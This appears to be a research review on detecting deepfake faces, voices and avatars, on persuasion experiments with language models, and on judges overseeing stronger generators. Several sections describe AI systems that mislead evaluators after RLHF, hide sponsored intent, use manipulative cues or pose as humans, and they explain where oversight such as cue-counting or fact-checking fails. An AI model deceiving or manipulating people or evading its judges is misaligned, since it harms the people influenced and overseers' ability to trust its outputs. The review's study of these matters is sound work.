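People do worse than chance at identifying some synthetic portraits. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), people judge certain AI-generated white faces to be real more often than they do photographs of actual people. They evidently notice a difference between the real and synthetic faces but misinterpret it.

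For video, the human results in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (February 2026) look far more encouraging than those in the older studies. Each of 271 people rated 20 silent five-second clips on a five-point scale from "definitely computer generated" to "definitely taken by camera". The clips came from a pool of 320, seven-eighths of them fake. The last column shows the average for the ten automated detectors tested on the same clips.

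| Generator | Viewers' catch rate | Viewers' AUROC | Detectors' AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AniFaceDiff (2024) | 96.1% | 99.4 | 48.7 |
| HyperReenact (2023) | 95.0% | 98.4 | 73.5 |
| FaceFusion (2022) | 75.0% | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| TPSMM (2022) | 67.5% | 90.4 | 65.8 |
| FaceVid (2021) | 59.0% | 89.2 | 67.1 |
| FADM (2023) | 55.0% | 90.2 | 75.8 |
| Four leading systems (2023–2024) | 47.5% | 91.4 | 57.7 |

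The viewers' average AUROC of 93.1 reflects their performance as a group, because the researchers averaged all the ratings of each clip before calculating it. With about 17 ratings per clip, one person's lapse hardly affects the result, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a single viewer would do.

The crowd caught only 47.5% of the leading systems' fakes, but this figure understates how well it could tell them from real clips. An AUROC of 91.4 means it rated a fake as more suspicious than a real clip about 91% of the time. The crowd was reluctant to call anything fake, and in six of the seven comparisons it flagged no real clips at all. A lower threshold would have caught many more fakes. The study's very high sensitivity score (a d′ of 7.01) also results from this lack of false alarms. The formula gives infinity when there are no false alarms, and the published values match a false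 alarm rate of one in ten billion, which 40 real clips can't establish.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) reports both individual and pooled results. Each of 200 people watched 60 videos. Half the participants saw clips from an existing benchmark, and the other half saw home recordings made on personal devices. Half the videos were face swaps.

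| Videos | One viewer's accuracy | Pooled accuracy | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 74.3% | 89.0% | 95.2 |
| Home recordings | 78.4% | 92.8% | 97.9 |

About six people rated each video. Six independent judges with these individual accuracies would reach 89% and 93% by majority vote, almost exactly the pooled results. The pooling also used people's confidence, which should have raised accuracy further, so the raters probably made some of the same errors. When a crowd was confidently wrong, it had usually taken a fake for real, as in 14 of 19 cases on the benchmark and all 8 on the home recordings.

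Individual accuracy was lower on newer, fully generated video. In the *DF26* study by Shykula and colleagues, viewers judged clips from 2025 and 2026 generators correctly about 64% of the time.

### Cloned voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether voice clones sound like the people they imitate and whether listeners can tell that they are AI-generated. Listeners judged a clone and its source to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognized a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

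Listeners did better in a 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues, catching about 73% of synthetic clips in both English and Mandarin, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The drop from 73% to 60% is consistent with synthetic voices getting better, but the two experiments used different recordings and procedures, so the drop doesn't show how much they improved.

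*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of synthetic voice from the speech company ElevenLabs: clones made from about four minutes of a real speaker's recordings, and invented voices that belonged to nobody. Clones could sound as real as human recordings but not more real, so voices have no equivalent yet of the synthetic faces that people judge more real than real faces. The researchers removed breaths and background noise from every recording, which treated human and synthetic voices equally but also removed cues that a listener on a real call might use.

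The clones in *VIPBench* (November 2026), a benchmark with 1,290 listeners, imitated their sources less successfully. The average "same speaker" score was 0.59 for a clone paired with its source and 0.26 for real recordings of two different people. Whether a clone passes as its source evidently depends on the cloning system and the speaker, so the 80% figure does not apply generally.

Small studies can be very misleading. *Can You Tell It's AI?* tested 22 listeners on scam-call recordings. They averaged 37.5% accuracy, but individual scores ranged from 2 to 14 out of 16.

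Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people on faces from Adobe Firefly and on the voice clones that Lavan and colleagues had made. Participants beat chance on both, but the researchers found no evidence that people who were better at detecting AI-generated faces were also better at detecting AI-generated voices. Confidence predicted accuracy for faces but not for voices, so an employee who feels sure about a caller's voice has little reason to trust that feeling.

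### Live conversations with avatars

All of these experiments used recordings, but Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, put 200 people on live video calls with AI avatars, for an average of about 11 minutes. Each avatar combined a synthetic face and voice with a language model, and had instructions to pose as a human and never mention AI. Participants chatted, took part in a mock job interview, planned a party or made up a story.

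Nobody told participants beforehand that they would meet an AI. The consent form described a study of how people experience video calls, and according to the instructions, they would meet a "study representative". After the call, participants read that their partner had been an AI system and then reported how long they had taken to realize it. Of the participants, 80.5% chose under 10 seconds, 13% chose 10 to 30 seconds, and 1% said they had never realized.

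The timings are hard to trust because the question came after the answer, when participants might not have wanted to admit being fooled and the cues would have seemed more obvious in hindsight than they had during the call. At least one person who chose "over 5 minutes" wrote that the giveaways had been there "from the very beginning". A button to press during the call would have recorded when participants became suspicious. The study also had no human partners, so it has no false alarm rate, and someone who suspects everybody on a poor video connection would have scored perfectly.

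People described faults specific enough that most of them probably did notice something. The most common cues were unnatural movement (18.0%), the tone and pattern of the voice (16.1%), facial expressions (11.3%) and an appearance of perfection (11.1%). Only 6.6% of responses mentioned slow replies, although the avatars took 3.79 seconds to answer on average, compared with about a quarter of a second in conversation between people. Still, people most often rated the picture, the voice and the conversation "quite realistic".

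If the ten-second answers are roughly right, most participants recognized the avatar before any real exchange. The greeting suggested for the casual chat is 61 words long, or about 24 seconds at the avatars' average speaking rate. So the 80.5% figure mainly reflects how these avatars looked and sounded, and better rendering could lower it a lot.

A live exchange should still give an overseer more evidence than a short clip, because it lasts longer and the face, voice, words and timing all have to be convincing together. The University of Florida (2026) reports that people outperformed detectors on deepfake videos, and one of the researchers suggested that this was because videos offer more cues. A conversation also provides a transcript, which a text detector can check. Barrington and colleagues tested detectors on avatars from two companies and measured error at the threshold where the miss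 rate equals the false alarm rate. On one company's avatars, the best text detector was wrong 8% of the time, compared with 23% for the best audio detector and 33% for the best video detector. On the other company's avatars, the same text detector was wrong 23% of the time.

The overseer can also act as the interrogator Schnell describes, for example by asking an unexpected question about last week's meeting, which a live impostor has to answer immediately. The participants had no reason to try this because their script had the avatar lead. A fraudster can also remove some of the extra evidence by keeping the call short or blaming a bad connection. A human fraudster who speaks through a voice or face filter would reply at normal speed and in ordinary language, so the transcript would contain no machine-written text to detect.

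### Training people to spot synthetic faces

If people misread cues they can already see, it should be possible to teach them to read the cues correctly. Dawel, George and colleagues did this with 45 people in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, a 2026 study led from the Australian National University. Participants rated around 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told them which faces were synthetic but left them to work out how the six qualities were related to that.

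The main result comes from *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues. Participants had to pick the one AI face out of three new faces. They were right 40% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, where guessing would give 33%. If impressions of real and fake faces form bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC rising from about 0.57 to 0.88. Every participant improved. A control study ruled out practice at the test as the explanation, and a Canadian laboratory got equally strong results.

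All the synthetic faces came from StyleGAN3, a GAN from 2021. In July 2026, the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) quoted Dawel as saying that the team still had to find out whether the training works on other AI faces. It might still work, because it teaches people that synthetic faces are too average, and a generator that reproduces common features better than rare ones might keep that bias as it improves. But a user of a current generator can ask for a crooked nose and an odd expression. Ivory and colleagues mention an earlier training study by McGuire and colleagues, the source of their Firefly faces, in which training made people more skeptical but not more accurate. That study used a different method, so it doesn't show that the Australian training would fail.

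That distinction between skill and suspicion matters for judging any training program. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a short session raised accuracy by 3.69 percentage points, but people got better at judging synthetic faces and worse at judging real ones. The University of Southampton reports better results from its 15-to-20-minute program, which directly teaches cues similar to those in the Australian one. In tests with more than 600 people, catch rates rose and false alarms fell, and the benefit remained 20 days later. Computer models trained on the same cues were more accurate than the trainees, at 94%.

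### Suspicion, rarity and stakes outside the laboratory

Nearly all these participants knew that some of what they saw or heard was fake. Outside the laboratory, people generally assume that what they see and hear is genuine until something makes them suspicious. Participants in the avatar study received no advance warning, but the study included no genuine calls for comparison.

Fakes are also far more common in these tests than in ordinary life. If fakes were rare and viewers still flagged 26% of authentic photographs, almost all the photographs they flagged would be authentic. People would probably become less suspicious, flagging fewer authentic photographs but also catching a smaller share of fakes. Catch rates are therefore likely lower in everyday browsing than in the laboratory.

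For a call about a large payment, the direction of the error is less clear. An accountant has more to lose than a paid volunteer and may know the executive's voice well, whereas most of the studies that Somoray and colleagues reviewed showed ordinary people the viewers didn't know. The accountant may also be in a hurry and reluctant to offend a superior, and none of these experiments recreates that pressure. They also record only the label a person chooses, but an employee might suspect the voice and still send the money, or believe it and still call back to check.

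## Experiments on whether more capable AI manipulates more effectively

Persuasion experiments measure what people believe or do after an attempt to influence them. This is closer to the harm per uncaught attempt in the accounting formula than a judgment of whether something is real or fake. Most experiments count every change of mind, whether the persuasion was honest or manipulative.

### Larger models and persuasive training

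*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

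A model trained with ten times as much compute moved opinions 1.59 points further (95% interval: 1.07 to 2.13). At that rate, each extra point requires a little over four times as much compute. Several other changes had effects at least as large.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computing | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training computing | 3.2 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
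| A reward model picks the replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| A reward model picks the replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ in their *post-training*, the training developers do after a model has learned to predict text. The study also used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much each possible reply will change the participant's mind. Letting it choose from at least 12 candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the most capable model, and can avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

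Among the models that companies had post-trained themselves, ten times as much computing added only 0.32 points, and the true gain could have been zero. Differences in post-training may have hidden the effect of size. The study's newest models date from early 2025, so it can't show whether the trend has continued since then.

Researchers disagree on which kind of persuasive training works. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small Llama model first on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. Among 835 participants, the second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the first stage alone. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing. In the *Levers* study, by contrast, training models to copy successful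 conversations made no reliable difference, but choosing their replies by predicted effect made them more persuasive.

A model's size seems to matter less when it writes only one message. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages written by 24 models on ten American political issues. The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), reports that 25,982 people took part and that the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. According to Bocconi University, the link between size and persuasion disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether the message was readable and on topic. The best models' messages were already both almost every time, which left little room to improve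 on either.

In a conversation, a model can answer objections and keep adding arguments. In the *Levers* study, a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4o, the difference was 41%. This could explain why model size helped more in conversation, although *Levers* compared the two formats for only these two models.

### More claims and more false claims

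The most persuasive models in the *Levers* study made many checkable claims in their conversations. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Instructions to use facts and evidence produced the most claims and the largest changes of opinion, but they also made the claims less accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with these instructions, compared with 78% with other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

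When the researchers gave open models identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims, since they don't appear to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive.

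This by-product could help an overseer who checks facts. An average conversation in the study had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims. Suppose a fact-checker has a 10% chance of spotting each false claim, independently of the others. The chance of spotting at least one is then about 9% in the average conversation and 50% in the highly persuasive one. Greater persuasive power can therefore make a conversation easier to catch by its content.

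The person in the conversation is unlikely to notice inaccurate claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers had almost no relationship to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

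### AI against expert persuaders

That study compared AI with several groups of people in text conversations about British policy. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Many then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

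| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters. The researchers changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

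Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one, but the unrestricted AI was more persuasive. Persuasive power can therefore increase as generative fidelity falls. The unrestricted AI was also easier to identify as a machine, because no person can type 294 words in under a second. A messaging service could treat that speed as a sign of automation, or limit how much an account can send. An operator who slowed the AI down to avoid notice would lose much of its persuasive advantage.

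AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. People who talked with an AI gave Save the Children an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had a neutral conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by only about 7 pence.

These effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. So the immediate result greatly overstates the lasting change in political opinions. A brief effect can still be enough for fraud, because someone who wires money to a fraudster loses it even if they change their mind the next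 day.

### Differences between models

Telling a model to use facts and evidence doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models with either a plain instruction to persuade or the *Levers* study's instruction to use information. The information prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, measured by how many people took the chatbot's side, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Overall, conversations with more sources and numbers weren't more persuasive, but those in which the model urged people to take some action were. The number of claims is therefore a useful measure of persuasive power only in some settings.

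Chen and colleagues conclude from indirect evidence that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. On immigration, chatbots won over 20.3 percentage points more people than a neutral video did, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement, but the conversations also took longer than the 30-to-60-second advertisements. The researchers ran one round in August 2025 and another in November. The second round used newer models, but it also had different participants and included arguments for both sides of each issue.

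One model, Grok 4, was in both rounds, so it can serve as a rough baseline for comparing results across them. The table shows each model's effect divided by Grok 4's effect in the same round.

| Older and newer model | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 → 1.61 | 1.25 → 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 1.01 → 1.32 | 0.92 → 1.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 1.11 → 1.27 | 1.11 → 1.27 |

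All six ratios rose, which fits the idea that newer models persuade better. But every ratio in a column depends on the same measurement of Grok 4, so an unusually weak result for Grok in November would raise all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a smaller, cheaper kind of model than Gemini 3, so that comparison isn't purely between generations.

A model can have greater general ability without being more persuasive. Chen and colleagues note that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad test of expert knowledge, yet it was the least persuasive model on most of their measures.

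### What a count of manipulative cues misses

None of these results separates manipulation from honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues tried to do so with Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group read cards with one-sided information. Two other groups talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. For one of these groups, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other, they told it only to pursue the goal without deceiving.

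An automated judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had manipulative instructions and in 8.8% when it did not. The two groups still did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes (strengthening an existing belief, switching sides, signing a petition and donating money).

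Manipulative instructions did help on some other measures. They led more people to strengthen their existing beliefs about investments, and more people to switch their preferred supplement. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether the cues caused these differences.

An overseer who counts cues could therefore catch many manipulative conversations and still miss much of the influence. Suppose each conversation has five model responses, cues occur independently, and the overseer flags any conversation with at least one cue. The overseer would flag about 84% of conversations with manipulative instructions and 37% of those without them. In the policy study, both kinds of conversation changed minds about equally often. If cues cluster in a few conversations, the overseer would flag fewer of both kinds.

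Counting cues also gives them all equal weight. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other groups or made people distrust their surroundings. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, so they would make up much of the count. The model may have used fear appeals when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't prove that such appeals backfire. The researchers also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests.

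Counting cues still makes sense if the aim is to stop manipulative behaviour, since deceiving or pressuring someone is objectionable even when it fails. It is much less useful for estimating which conversations did the most harm. Training a model to avoid the cues might lower the count with little change in how many people the model influences.

### Sponsored books and hidden intentions

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment that measured influence and awareness in the same people. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of more than 5,000. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models,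 including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The last column gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Named them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
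| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot actively persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades but hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but active persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. Its most effective tactics were adding warnings and caveats to its descriptions of unsponsored books and describing those books briefly and flatly. It rarely invented facts, so a fact-checker would have found much less to object to than in the political conversations. To catch the manipulation, an overseer would have had to compare how the chatbot treated sponsored and unsponsored books.

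Warnings and labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. Even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the chatbot's influence intact. The researchers suggest that people often saw the label without treating the chatbot's advice as sales talk.

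Hiding the intent made the chatbot less noticeable but also less persuasive. When it persuaded openly, 22.3% of participants noticed bias, compared with 14.6% when it hid its intent. To estimate how much influence went unnoticed, take the increase in sponsored choices over the search page and multiply it by the share of people who noticed nothing:

- Open persuasion: (61.2 − 22.4) × (1 − 0.223) = 30 percentage points
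- Hidden intent: (40.7 − 22.4) × (1 − 0.146) = 16 percentage points

This calculation assumes that noticing bias and being persuaded are independent. If everyone who noticed the bias resisted, all the extra choices would come from people who did not notice it, which is 39 points for open persuasion and 18 for hidden intent. If the chatbot swayed everyone who noticed, the figures would be about 17 and 4. Open persuasion has the larger unnoticed effect under each assumption.

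In this case, concealment raised the miss rate only from 78% to 85% and cut the extra choices by more than half. A seller who wanted to influence as many unsuspecting customers as possible would therefore do better to persuade openly. Open persuasion also produced more extra choices for each customer who noticed something (1.7, compared with 1.3). Hiding the intent would make sense mainly for a seller who had to keep suspicion below a fixed level. The results imply that roughly 10% of people reported bias even when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, so hidden persuasion was not much more noticeable than listing those books first.

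A more capable model might be able to hide its intent with less loss of influence, but this study can't test that. It varied the model's instructions, and the five models, all among the best available at the time, did not differ significantly. With only about 80 people per model in each chatbot condition, it could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The researchers also tested open persuasion in January 2026 and the labelled and hidden versions in February, so they did not randomly assign people between the January and February conditions.

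The harm in each case was probably small. Participants could swap their book for a $1 bonus, and most did so in every condition. Participants the chatbot had actively persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions.

### Whether realistic video changes more minds

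Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether video persuades more than text, which it might because people tend to trust what they can see. Their deepfakes of a political scandal convinced many Americans, but no more of them than the same story did as text or audio (cited in Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*). Video may still help other fakes, and Spearing and colleagues also cite evidence that a deepfake can make an accompanying false text more credible.

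*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) compared fake videos with real recordings of the same scripts. In one script, a fictional official admits to taking a bribe, and the researchers made the fake with face-swap software. In the other, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat, and the researchers made the fake with a video generator, using a three-minute recording of the actor. The table shows the share of viewers who believed the person was guilty because of the video. The researchers did not test a general warning with the influencer video.

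| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, face swap | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, generated | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

Without a warning, both fakes were about as convincing as the real recordings, so more realistic video could hardly have changed more minds. With only 37 to 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The stories in the two fakes also differed, so their similar results don't show that the newer technology adds nothing.

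Spearing and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of realism. They used one video generator to make two versions of a fake witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run crash. The script was the same, but the witness had a British accent in one version and an Indian accent in the other. British participants thought the Indian-accented version was less likely to be fake, and it also made them slightly more likely to believe the accusation. The researchers suspect that flaws in a synthetic voice are easier to hear in a familiar accent.

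If they are right, better perceptual fidelity increases influence, but only a little. Accent explained about 1% of the variation in how guilty people thought the politician was, compared with about 13% for a deepfake warning. The accents may also have affected viewers in other ways, since people associate them with different social groups. A cleaner test would show viewers the same speaker and script at several levels of visual and vocal quality.

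### Influence after people know a video is fake

In Clark and Lewandowsky's three experiments, warning viewers that the video was a deepfake reduced its influence but did not eliminate it. Some viewers may not have believed the warning, but even among those who said they thought it was fake, about half still judged the person guilty because of what the video contained (54%, 45% and 50% in the three experiments).

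The setup may have contributed to this. Both the crime and the official were fictional, so participants had no real events to consider and may have treated the video as part of the story. Some might also have reasoned that a fake confession could describe a real crime. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the task's framing could explain some of the influence.

Spearing and colleagues nevertheless found the same pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Warned participants still thought the politician was more likely to be guilty than participants who had seen no video did. In the second experiment, the researchers also attacked the witness's credibility, for example by saying that she had fraud convictions. The warning and the attack together removed only about half of the video's effect. One explanation is that people want a complete account of an event, and if they reject the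 accusation, they no longer know who was driving the car.

In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that deepfakes of politicians reduced support for them even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

Lasting influence makes detection less valuable if the overseer only adds a label. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, 10.4% of people who saw a version with the confession obscured thought the official was guilty. The unlabelled fake raised this by 76 percentage points and the labelled fake by 37, so the label prevented about half of the effect. The accounting formula, which counts a caught attempt as harmless, then becomes

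remaining harm = attempts × harm per uncaught attempt × (1 − ½ × catch rate).

In the earlier example, a strong overseer faces 1,000 attempts, each of which does $10,000 of harm if missed. With a 90% catch rate, the remaining harm is $5.5 million, compared with $1.0 million under the original formula. If better generation lowers the catch rate to 80% and raises the harm per uncaught attempt by 20%, the total becomes $7.2 million. That is about 1.3 times the previous total, whereas the original formula gave 2.4 times. Most of the rise now comes from the greater harm of each attempt, because catching a fake prevents less harm than the original formula assumed.

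Incorrect labels can also make people doubt real videos. A false deepfake warning on the official's real confession reduced the share who believed it from 89.7% to 65.8%. Even the general warning made people less likely to think he was guilty, but not more likely to call the real video a deepfake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a 2023 experiment, people watched one deepfake and four genuine videos after being told that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and no other video, and nearly half selected more than one video.

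These results apply to people who watch a fake video after a warning. A platform prevents the effect if it removes the video before anyone sees it. A bank can also prevent a loss by holding a suspicious transfer, even if the customer still believes the caller.

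## Experiments in which a judge oversees a more capable generator

Someone who asks an AI system for a computer program needs to know whether the program works. A detector of machine-made text is no help, because it can't check this and the user already knows that a machine wrote the program. The overseer here is a judge, a person or another AI model, who has to decide whether an answer is wrong or misleading.

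One argument is that judging gets harder as the capability gap grows, because a more capable generator makes fewer of the blunders that a weaker judge would notice. The errors that remain tend to be subtle. If someone has trained or instructed the generator to mislead, it may also be able to predict which errors the judge will miss.

The counterargument is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Someone who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to find the two that multiply to 8,051, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. That check works equally well however capable the generator is, because a wrong pair of numbers will not multiply to 8,051.

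Many answers have no such check. A judge can confirm that a program has a security flaw from a single example, but may have to search the whole program to confirm that it has none. The outcome therefore depends on the task and on how quickly judges improve compared with generators.

### Catching the mistakes of stronger models

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and logic. Each model then judged answers from all 15 without seeing the correct solutions. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected. To compare generators fairly, the researchers measured this rate on problems that every generator got wrong at least once.

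Nearly every judge had more trouble with stronger generators. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones would be 58.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

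Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their answers easy for the judge to reject. Strong generators were more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Other causes may have added to the drop. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may tend to miss the same errors. Some answer keys may also be wrong, in which case a strong generator's correct answer would be counted as an error the judge missed.

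A judge can catch a smaller share of a stronger generator's errors and still miss fewer of them, because the stronger generator makes fewer errors. Suppose the weak generator gets 100 of 200 answers wrong and the strong one gets 20 wrong. At the catch rates above, the judge misses 32 errors from the weak generator and about 17 from the strong one. But if someone instructs each generator to give 100 wrong answers, the judge misses 32 from the weak one and 83 from the strong one. Greater ability reduces honest mistakes but not deliberate deception, so the falling catch rate matters much more for manipulation than for honest mistakes.

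More capable judges weren't reliably better at checking the generator's answers. On math problems of medium difficulty, judges that were better at mathematics checked answers more accurately, but on hard problems accuracy leveled off at around 65%. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they sometimes rejected a correct answer because their own was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. When the generator was strong, using GPT-4o as the judge improved results little more than using a 7-billion-parameter model.

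### Training on human approval

Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can also make a generator harder to judge. In RLHF, a reward model stands in for human raters. If raters approve some wrong answers, the training can reward the generator for producing more like them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, on ratings of answers to this kind of question and on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of answers. They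 rewarded the programming model for passing each problem's two easiest tests, which imitated how people check code.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. After training on task-specific ratings, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of the story answers, worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including false statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

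Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained programming model.

But the training setup had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer. The question-answering model often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check its answers because it didn't receive the stories at all. Sounding convincing was therefore almost the only way to get a higher reward.

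Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment that used general preferences. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, so access to the facts accounted for much of the improvement.

They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors became more convincing. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, which had a milder version of the same problem. Wen and colleagues showed that people approved more wrong answers after this training, but their study is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. It is better evidence of what can happen when the reward depends on how an answer sounds and the facts are missing.

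### Why the slopes matter

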